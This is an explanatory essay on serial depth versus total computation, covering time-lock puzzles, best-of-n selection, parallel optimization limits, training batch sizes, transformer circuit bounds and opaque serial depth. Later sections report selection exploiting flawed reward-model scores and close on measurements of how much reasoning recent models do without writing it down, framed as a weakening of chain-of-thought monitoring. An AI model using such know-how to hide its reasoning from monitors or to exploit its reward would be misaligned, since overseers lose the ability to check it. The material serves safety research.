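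A theoretical advance in October 2026 did not remove this practical obstacle. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slightly slower than exponential growth. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

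### Two cryptographic puzzles

Cryptographers have built puzzles that require mainly total computation or mainly serial depth. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed a time-lock puzzle in 1996 to keep a message secret for a chosen length of time. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number N, then publishes N, a starting number and a count t. The solver has to square the starting number, take the remainder after dividing by N, and repeat both steps on each new remainder until they have done t squarings. The final remainder unlocks the message.

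Repeated squaring starts with a number, squares it, divides by N, keeps the remainder, and then does the same to that remainder. With N = 77 and a starting number of 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. For large N, no one knows how to get the thousandth remainder much faster than by computing the 999 before it, unless they know N's prime factors. The theorem that low-degree polynomials have shallow circuits doesn't help, because every squaring doubles the degree.

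The maker, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, has a shortcut. A thousand squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1000. The maker can replace the exponent 2^1000 with 16, its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The answer is then the remainder of 2^16 on division by 77, which is 9. This shortcut lets the maker set a puzzle that takes years to solve without spending years computing the answer.

Rivest published a puzzle of this type, LCS35, in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It required almost 80 trillion squarings modulo a 2,048-bit N, and Rivest expected this to take about 35 years, allowing for improvements in hardware. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. By then, a rival team using specially programmed chips was on course to finish the same calculation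 after about two months of computing.

A thousand more desktop machines would not have helped Fabrot, because each squaring in the chain needed the result of the one before. The rival team instead sped up each squaring, which consists of many small multiplications that can run in parallel. The puzzle fixed the number of squarings, but the time they took depended on the hardware.

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring needs this much depth, and anyone who can factor N can use the maker's shortcut. Much of the work of factoring can be split among many machines, so factoring N is another way to reduce serial depth by doing more total computation. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number with the help of the company's AI model and idle graphics chips, but that non-quantum computers still could not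 factor a 2,048-bit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears as Mathematicians Ask What* (2026) reports that rumors of a much faster method spread in late November without public evidence.

Proof-of-work puzzles, which Bitcoin uses to decide who may add the next entries to its shared ledger, require a large amount of total computation instead of many serial steps. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and the solver has to find an input whose hash begins with, say, 40 zeros. No one knows a better method than trying inputs until one works, which takes about a trillion attempts on average. If each machine makes a million attempts per second, one machine needs about 13 days and a thousand machines need about 18 minutes.

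Bitcoin's puzzle takes a fixed amount of time only if the number of machines stays the same. As more machines join, Bitcoin's software makes the puzzle harder so that solutions keep arriving about every ten minutes. The chance that a hash starts with 40 zero bits is about one in a trillion, so finding one counts as 40 bits of optimization. A trillion processors could find one in about the time a single processor takes to compute a few hashes.

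## Choosing among many candidates and improving one step by step

In most searches, unlike in a proof-of-work puzzle, a failed attempt can help with the next one. An agent writing a plan can usually tell which of two drafts is better long before any draft is good, and it can start its next attempts from the better one. This can greatly reduce the total work, but it adds serial depth, because the agent can't start improving a draft until it knows which draft to improve.

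### Counting bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the formula for optimization strength in bits. The strength is log2(1/f), where f is the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent values at least as much as the one it reached. A fraction of one half gives one bit, and each further halving adds another.

For example, suppose a van leaves a depot, makes eight deliveries and returns. There are 40,320 possible orders. If a planner picks an order and only 315 orders (including its own) are at least as short, it has achieved log2(40,320/315) = 7 bits. The shortest route is the same length in reverse, so two orders tie for shortest, and finding either achieves about 14.3 bits, the maximum for this problem.

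The measure uses only the routes' ranking by length, not how much their lengths differ. The shortest route might save only a few meters over the 315th, so the extra 7.3 bits could be worth almost nothing. The result also depends on which outcomes go into the pool. If the pool contained only routes that an experienced driver would consider, the same route would score fewer bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) handles this by specifying a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

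An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and "the number of trials in series on the critical path", which are roughly total work and serial depth. Under MinibearRex's repost of the essay (2012), Richard Kennaway wondered whether to measure bits per second instead. He pointed out that this would make optimization power proportional to clock speed, though speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. It is simpler to measure the bits separately and ask how many trials and rounds a given number of bits takes. A round is a batch of trials that run at the same time, with all results available before the agent chooses the next batch.

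### What n draws can buy

Best-of-n means drawing n independent candidates, which can all be done in one round, and keeping the one that scores highest. If the target is the best millionth of all candidates, each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, so n draws have at most an n-in-a-million chance. The same reasoning applies to any target, so selection can raise the probability of hitting it at most n-fold, or by log2 n bits. That is about 10 bits for a thousand draws and about 20 for a million. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of draws.

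A lucky run can exceed this limit. The winner of a million draws has about a 1% chance of being in the top hundred-millionth, which would count as nearly 27 bits. On average, luck adds about 0.8 bits to log2 n.

The gain in score depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of a thousand draws then averages 82, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million averages 99 (4.9 standard deviations above), and the best of a billion averages about 111. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the general rule that for a very large number of draws n, the expected gain approaches √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which grows extremely slowly.

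Researchers who study language models usually measure selection by its divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the model's ordinary behavior. For each answer that selection might return, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised its probability, then average over the answers returned. For best-of-n the result is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Suppose a candidate scores higher than a fraction u of the pool. To win, it must beat n − 1 rivals, each with probability u, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner of n draws, ln u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. With a million draws, the divergence is 12.8 in natural logarithms, or about 18.5 bits. It is less than 20 bits because only a candidate at the top of the pool gets the full millionfold increase in probability.

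*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, since selection has less effect when a model repeats itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a bound that accounts for this repetition. If a model already gives a certain answer half the time, selection can at most double that answer's probability, however many draws there are.

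Best-of-n uses its divergence efficiently. Aouad and colleagues prove that when scores are normally distributed, a divergence of K can't raise the average score by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For a million draws, the limit is 5.1 standard deviations, and best-of-n reaches 4.9. To do much better with a million draws, an agent has to change the pool it draws from.

### Building each round on the last

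Suppose an agent draws four candidates, keeps the best, draws four variations on that one, and so on for ten rounds. Each round gives two bits of optimization. If every round builds on the last, the bits add up, so the agent gets 20 bits from 40 draws instead of the roughly one million it would need in a single round. If it starts from scratch in every round, it has only picked the best of 40, which gives 5.3 bits.

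Suppose a machine has ten dials with four settings each, and one of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations is best. If the machine runs a little better with each correct dial, an agent can try all four settings of the first dial, keep the best, and do the same for each remaining dial. It will find the best combination in 40 trials.

There are many ways to divide 20 bits into rounds. In general, b bits in r rounds take 2^(b/r) draws per round:

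| Rounds | Draws per round | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

Most of the reduction in total work comes from using two rounds instead of one, which cuts it by a factor of 512. Going from ten rounds to twenty doesn't reduce it further. An agent with plenty of processors and little time might choose two rounds, while one with a single processor might choose ten. Operators of language models face a similar choice between one long chain of reasoning and many short attempts.

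The best-known illustration comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), which uses it to explain natural selection. The target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible phrases of that length, about 1.2 × 10^40, so hitting the target counts as 133 bits. A computer that typed a trillion random phrases per second would take, on average, more than 20 billion times the age of the universe to hit it.

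Dawkins's program started with a random phrase, made many copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process with that copy. Three runs reached the target in between 41 and 64 generations. If each generation has 100 copies and each character has a 5% chance of changing, the program needs fewer than 100 generations on average, or fewer than 10,000 phrases in total. Choosing the best of 10,000 random phrases in one round would give only about 13 bits of optimization.

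Cumulative selection works here because the program can score partial success, ranking a phrase with five correct letters above one with four. A login page gives the same refusal to a password guess with seven of eight letters correct as to a guess with none. An attacker therefore can't improve on earlier guesses and has to keep trying new ones from the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters. These guesses can be divided among machines, so a million machines would finish the search a million times sooner than one.

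Now suppose the login program compares the letters in order and stops at the first mismatch. It then takes slightly longer to reject a guess when more of the opening letters are correct. An attacker who can time the rejections finds the first letter in at most 26 guesses, then the second, and gets the whole password in at most 208. But the attacker can't find the second letter until the first is right, so the attack takes eight rounds, one for each letter. With 676 machines, the attacker could test two letters at a time and finish in four rounds. Testing all eight at once would again require all 209 billion guesses.

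If the program instead revealed how many letters were in the right place, the attacker wouldn't need those rounds. The attacker could submit an arbitrary guess and all 200 of its single-letter variations at the same time. The differences in the count would reveal the entire password. The same method works on Dawkins's phrase. Testing one random phrase and its 728 single-character variations in a single round reveals every character, so Dawkins's program didn't need successive generations.

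Visible partial success therefore reduces the total work, but it requires serial depth only when one success must come before the next becomes visible. It can also mislead, because a system that accepts only visible improvements may get stuck on a solution that it would have to make worse before reaching a better one.

### How many rounds optimization needs

Optimization theorists have studied the number of rounds most closely for convex functions. The aim is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, where walking downhill from any point eventually leads to the bottom. The algorithm gets the surface's height and slope only at the points it queries. The standard method, gradient descent, takes a step downhill after each query and gets within ε of the lowest height after about 1/ε² steps.

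For surfaces that may have sharp creases, Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved that querying many points at once doesn't help at first in the worst case. Even with any number of queries per round that is polynomial in the number of dimensions, d, an algorithm does no better on the worst surfaces than with one query at a time for roughly the first d^(1/3) rounds. Arkadi Nemirovski had published a very similar construction in 1994, which Balkanski and Singer didn't know about when they wrote their paper. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended the limit to about √d rounds. With a million dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these limits are 100 and 1,000 rounds. During these rounds, the guaranteed error shrinks only like 1/√r after r rounds, so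 halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The proof resembles the badly written login program. The surface is defined by N hidden random directions in a fixed order. Its height at a point is the largest of N numbers, where the i-th is the point's coordinate along the i-th direction minus an offset of i × γ. To reach a low point, the algorithm has to make all N numbers small, so it needs to know every direction. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any point chosen without knowledge of it, so the point's coordinate along that direction is tiny, about 1/√d. Even in a huge batch, no point is likely to have a coordinate large enough to overcome the offset. The answers therefore reveal at most one new direction per round.

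This also explains the d^(1/3). The handicap γ has to be about 1/√d to hide the later directions, so the handicaps add up to about N/√d. The bowl is only about 1/√N deep, and the argument fails once the handicaps exceed this depth, which happens when N passes d^(1/3). Bubeck and colleagues reached √d by adding a steep wall to the surface, which hides the directions from every point that isn't close to the center. Near the center, coordinates are smaller, so a smaller handicap is enough.

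Beyond √d rounds, asking questions in parallel can reduce the number of rounds, but it takes far more questions in total. Suppose there are a million dimensions and the required accuracy is one ten-thousandth. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, the best method that uses one question per round needs about ten million rounds. The parallel method of Bubeck and colleagues needs about 46,000 rounds but uses around 5 × 10^18 questions, roughly 500 billion times as many. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) proves limits of this kind for smoother surfaces and for other ways of measuring distance.

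These theorems concern the worst surfaces mathematicians could construct, and other problems need very few rounds. Suppose we want to choose 1,000 sites for weather stations from a million candidates. A new station adds less information when others are already nearby, and functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. The obvious method adds one station at a time, recalculating the value of every remaining site before picking the most useful one, so it takes 1,000 rounds. Until 2018, the best known algorithms needed a number of rounds that could grow in proportion to n, the number of candidates. Balkanski and Singer describe how their earlier work and a series of follow-ups cut this to about log n, which is around 20 for a million candidates, before constant factors. The new algorithms guarantee about 63% of the best possible value, essentially the same as the one-at-a-time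 method.

Diminishing returns make this possible. The value a site adds can only fall as the network grows, so an algorithm can permanently discard any site that would add little now. It can then add a large batch of the remaining sites in one round. An algorithm can't discard directions this way on Nemirovski's surface, because a direction that has had no effect on any answer so far may matter in the next round.

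### Steps and examples in neural network training

Training a neural network is also optimization in rounds. The training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower its loss, which measures its errors on example data. In each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one a small change to the parameters that would lower the loss on it, and applies the average of these changes. Processors can handle all the examples in a batch at once, but each step must start from the parameters that the previous step produced. For a given network, the serial depth is therefore proportional to the number of steps, S, and the total work is proportional to the number of examples processed, E.

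A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction, and a larger batch gives a better one. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated that the progress per step equals the maximum possible progress divided by 1 + N/B. Here B is the batch size and N, the noise scale, measures how much the examples disagree. If progress per step shrinks by this factor, the number of steps grows by it:

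S = S_min × (1 + N/B).

Since E = B × S, the number of examples is S_min × (B + N). It is smallest for tiny batches, where it approaches E_min = S_min × N. Combining these equations gives the trade-off

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The equation for S can also be written as S = S_min + E_min/B. This has the same form as D + W/P, the upper limit for a greedy schedule, with the batch size in place of the number of processors.

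Suppose training needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

McCandlish and colleagues called E_min/S_min, here 1,000, the critical batch size. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples. Larger batches soon become wasteful. In their tests on eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That batch size ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of moments of play for the computer game Dota 2.

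Recent work keeps the distinction between steps and examples but has revised much of the rest. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly by taking saved copies of partly trained language models, continuing to train each with several batch sizes, and finding the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly, and leveled off at about 4,096 documents. Estimates based on the noise scale had been several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained a billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly lower loss. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact way to estimate the critical batch size.

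Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that larger batches need fewer examples once the loss gets low enough, contrary to the 2018 equation, which implies that larger batches always need more examples to reach the same loss. The finding applies to the training schedules now in common use, which keep the step size constant for most of the run. The paper also reports a minimum batch size for each target loss. With smaller batches, no number of steps reaches the target, so extra serial depth cannot always replace parallel work.

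*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) gives a formula for the loss with separate terms for batch size and number of steps. The first term shrinks as batches get larger and the second shrinks as the number of steps grows, so if a deadline fixes the number of steps, even an infinitely large batch would not remove the second term. Fitted to a large set of training runs, the formula implies that the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.57th power of the amount of data. Training on ten times as much text then takes batches about 3.7 times as large but only about 2.7 times as many steps, so the serial depth of training grows much more slowly than its total computation.

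The minimum number of steps also depends on the training method. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) compares plain gradient descent on batches with a variant that uses only the direction of each parameter's change. In a theoretical model of some tasks, plain gradient descent gains almost nothing from batches larger than one example, while the variant can use increasingly large batches as the data grows. So S_min may be as high as it is only because nobody has yet used a better algorithm, as with the thousand rounds of the old method for placing weather stations.

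### Selecting on a flawed score

All these bit counts are based on the agent's own score. If that score is a flawed substitute for what the designers want, selecting for it may favor plans that exploit its errors. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a glitch that gives it an enormous score regardless of its quality. The highest-scoring of 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of being one of these, and the highest-scoring of 100,000 almost certainly is. Measured by score, that plan represents about 13 bits of optimization, because only one plan in 10,000 scores that high, but on average it is no better than a random plan.

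Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that something like this happens with language models. These are often trained with a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. To measure true quality reliably, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers using a small model's scores. According to a summary by Aouad and colleagues, the large model's score for the selected answers at first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then stalled or fell.

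Best-of-n can cause this decline even without training or any attempt building on another. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer mathematics problems and picked the answers that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy on school-level problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per problem. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold.

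Such declines were uncommon in other experiments. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of tasks, choosing from up to 32 answers. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen by about 6 percentage points at 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, by up to 17 points.

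Gui and colleagues trace the difference to how often the score makes very large errors. An extremely high score can come from a very good answer or from a very large error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to quality, very large errors are so rare that a high score remains good evidence of quality, and drawing more answers keeps helping. If very large errors are more common, as with the glitch, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality. The winner is then no better than a random answer, and it can be worse if the score makes its largest errors on bad answers.

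The information used to build the score also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of pairs of answers, then selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best improvement grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the number of answers worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Drawing more than that uses more computation and risks selecting for the reward model's errors.

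Several methods reduce the damage while still using many candidates. Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of answers that looked unusual, and accuracy on the school-level problems was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule whose performance provably does not degrade as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n that, like a quantilizer, doesn't always take the top candidate.

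A designer can't rule out a flaw in the score by testing with a small number of candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting only the top fraction δ of answers has almost no effect until the number of draws approaches 1/δ. If the score is wrong only for the top ten-thousandth of answers, the flaw can change the average result of best-of-100 by at most 1% of the full range of quality. But if an operator then rents a thousand times as many processors and draws 100,000 answers in the same time, the chosen answer will nearly always come from the top fraction, where the score is wrong.

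## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

The planning agent in earlier examples could simulate as many steps as its budget allowed, but a language model that has to answer without writing any reasoning first can't. Its network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has nearly the same serial depth for a hard question as for an easy one, although the total computation in that pass can be enormous.

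### Wide and shallow

A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, often a few thousand of them. Each layer then updates every list in two stages. First, attention compares each token with the tokens before it and mixes in an average of their information, weighted by how relevant each one seems. Then a small feed-forward network processes each token's list separately.

A token's update in layer 5 depends on results from layer 4 but not on the other updates in layer 5, so a layer can process all the tokens at the same time. Results pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 5 can use a result from layer 20 only if the model writes it into its output, which later passes take as input.

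Google's Gemma 3 1B has about a billion parameters and 26 layers, and reads up to 32,768 tokens. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token, or about 65 trillion operations for a full-length text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the serial depth is at most 4,490. The parallelism, W/D, is therefore around 15 billion, compared with about 870 for the search over 1,024 plans.

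Doubling the length of the text more than doubles the total work, because each token is also compared with more earlier tokens, but it adds only eight steps to the depth. Four of the 26 layers attend to the whole text, and each of them has to add up two long lists of numbers, one after the other. If the numbers are added in pairs, a list twice as long takes one more round, so each of these layers needs two more steps. The other 22 layers look back only 512 tokens, so their depth doesn't change.

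### Why a fixed number of layers fits into TC0

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about transformers. The central result is that, under certain assumptions, a TC0 circuit (constant depth, polynomial size, with majority gates) can compute anything that a transformer computes in one forward pass. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together.

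The hard part is attention, which has to add up information from all n tokens. With two-input gates this takes about log n rounds. Majority gates can do it in a constant number. The simplest case is counting how many of n bits are 1:

1. A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether at least k of the bits are 1. The circuit runs this test for every k from 1 to n at the same time.
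2. The count is exactly k if the test for k passes and the test for k + 1 fails.
3. Each binary digit of the count is an OR over all the values of k that have a 1 in that place.

This takes four levels of gates for any number of bits. A more complicated version adds n multi-digit numbers.

The circuit can also do the other operations in a layer, such as multiplying and dividing short numbers, in constant depth and for all tokens in parallel. If one layer needs c levels of gates, L layers need L × c. Neither L nor c depends on the length of the text, so the total depth is constant. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the text.

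The proof assumes that each number inside the network has limited precision, with at most a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, log n is about 17, close to the 16-bit numbers that many models use. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful, but that theorists widely regard it as unrealistic.

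If the number of bits used for each number stays fixed while texts get longer, transformers become weaker. They then fall within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, and circuits in AC0 provably can't decide a majority vote. This is partly because adding 1 to a large enough number leaves it unchanged after rounding, so a network that counts by adding can't count past a certain point. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) show in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* that transformers with fixed precision and no information about word order can recognize that a text contains exactly five copies of the letter a, but can't determine for every text whether it has more a's than b's, even if they generate text before answering.

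The other assumption, also made for circuits, is uniformity, which means that either the same weights are used for texts of every length or a simple procedure generates the weights for each length.

TC0 is a fairly tight upper bound on what these networks can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with log-precision numbers can compute everything in TC0 if the list of numbers for each token can grow polynomially with the length of the text. In principle, such a transformer could count, sort, and multiply or divide long numbers in one forward pass.

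### What the limit rules out

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles in one forward pass. Under similar unproved assumptions, one forward pass of such a transformer is also not enough to decide whether a route exists between two stations in an arbitrarily large rail network, evaluate arbitrary circuits, or find the best policy for a Markov decision process. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that it was still unknown whether TC0 equals P. If the two are equal, the theorem excludes none of these tasks.

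The limit also applies only to solving a problem at every length. A transformer with enough layers can solve the problem for 20 shuffles, or for 20,000. Real models have a maximum text length, so the practical question is how many layers a given length requires.

Some tasks need surprisingly few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that transformers can track the cups, and determine whether a route connects two points, if the number of layers grows in proportion to log n. For the cups, the layers can combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, round by round. If each round takes four layers, Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in its family, has enough layers (62) for 15 rounds, which can combine 32,768 shuffles. Four more layers would double the number of shuffles. Making a fixed number of layers polynomially wider would leave the network in TC0.

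Problems like circuit value are harder. A transformer with log n layers still corresponds to a circuit of polylogarithmic depth, so if NC is smaller than P, it can't solve P-complete problems at every input length either. For these problems, a little extra depth lets the network simulate only a few more steps, whereas for the cups it doubles the length the network can handle.

### Filler tokens add work but no depth

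An operator can make a model do more computation before it answers, without adding layers, by padding the question with meaningless tokens such as a row of dots. Researchers call these filler or pause tokens. Every layer processes them alongside the real text, which gives the network more room for intermediate results, but the longest chain of operations still passes through the layers only once. Written reasoning lengthens that chain because the model has to finish each token before it starts the next.

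*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows how much this extra width can achieve. In its construction, each filler token represents one gate or wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers compute one level of gates. With log-precision numbers and polynomially many filler tokens, a transformer can compute exactly the functions in TC0, so the filler tokens do not remove the constant-depth limit.

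Nobody has proved that filler tokens add anything in the log-precision case, because known lower bounds for TC0 are too weak. For fixed precision, London and Kanade proved that transformers with filler tokens can solve problems that those without can't, provided that the weights may differ for each text length. They also proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that however many layers a fixed-precision transformer has, some deeper transformer can solve problems that it can't, even if the shallower one gets polynomially many filler tokens.

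London and Kanade then tested whether small transformers could learn to use the extra computation that filler tokens allow. The task was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. In a standard language model, each token can see only the tokens before it, so only the last one sees the whole string. A two-layer transformer with this restriction did no better than guessing once the strings reached 100 bits. When every token could see the whole string, accuracy was nearly perfect up to 200 bits. Accuracy was higher still when they restored the restriction and added one filler token per bit.

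However, none of the networks did better than chance at any length unless training also supplied correct intermediate results. The shallow network could represent the computation but didn't learn it from final answers alone.

Early tests on large language models found little benefit from filler tokens, but more recent models seem able to use them. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 competition mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained a sequence of counting numbers before the answer. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much.

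The counting numbers contain no information about the problem, so a natural explanation is that the model used the extra positions for parallel computation. But models are sensitive to wording, and the padding may also have prompted the model to answer more carefully. The gain of six percentage points is small compared with what written reasoning usually adds on such problems.

### Counting the steps between readable text

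One layer can contain more steps than another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a finer measure than the number of layers, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest serial computation a model can perform between two human-readable steps.

To calculate serial depth, an analyst first marks which points in the computation are readable, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens, and then finds the longest chain of operations from one readable point to the next that doesn't pass through another. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one step, as does applying a simple function to a single number. Adding k numbers in pairs counts as log2 k steps, rounded up.

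Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and replaces a negative sum with zero (1 step), for 4 steps in all.
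- The output multiplies four results by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, each of the two sums would take ten rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise to 25. The number of multiplications would rise from 24 to more than a million.

Strictly, the measure refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs as the network. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in the network as its designers built it. This gives an upper bound, because a shallower circuit might exist. For the Gemma 3 models, reading texts of the maximum length, the results were:

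| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it does roughly 27 times as much computation per token, but its serial depth is only 2.6 times as great. Nearly all of the extra depth comes from extra layers.

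These figures are much larger than the number of reasoning steps a model could carry out. A typical layer in the 1B model has 169 steps. Attention accounts for 71 of them and the feed-forward network for 28. The layer also rescales the numbers four times to keep them within a convenient range, which takes another 68 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates serial depth automatically. It misses some ways of shortening the path, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. This model had 64 experts per layer and 91 billion parameters, with about 11 billion used for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They took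 this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are likely to be shallower than ordinary ones.

About two-thirds of the difference comes from the number of layers. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48. At Gemma's rate of about 235 steps per layer, 28 layers would have a depth of about 6,600. The rest of the difference arises because the mixture-of-experts model's layers are shallower, at 146 steps each. That might not be due to the experts either, because Gemma's layers rescale their numbers unusually often. The mixture-of-experts figure is also for a text of only 512 tokens, although text length makes little difference to depth.

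Adding experts makes a model bigger without making it deeper. Experts run in parallel, so doubling their number adds many parameters but hardly any serial steps. A 28-layer model without experts would also be shallow.

Opaque serial depth depends on a judgment about what people can read. If a model's written reasoning stopped making sense to readers, its tokens would no longer count as readable points, and the depth between such points would be far greater. Sheffield and colleagues have written a more specific version of the measure so that AI companies can report how much serial reasoning their designs allow without written steps.

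### How much recent models work out without writing

An upper bound on depth limits what a network could compute, but it doesn't show what the network has learned to do. Researchers measure that by giving a model problems and making it answer immediately. They often express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

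Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on mathematics. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended these tests to 43 sets of tasks from different fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

GPT-6 Astra then exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates its horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

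The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, says that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

AISI studies this because operators commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The monitor can't read reasoning that the other system doesn't write down. In AISI's full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

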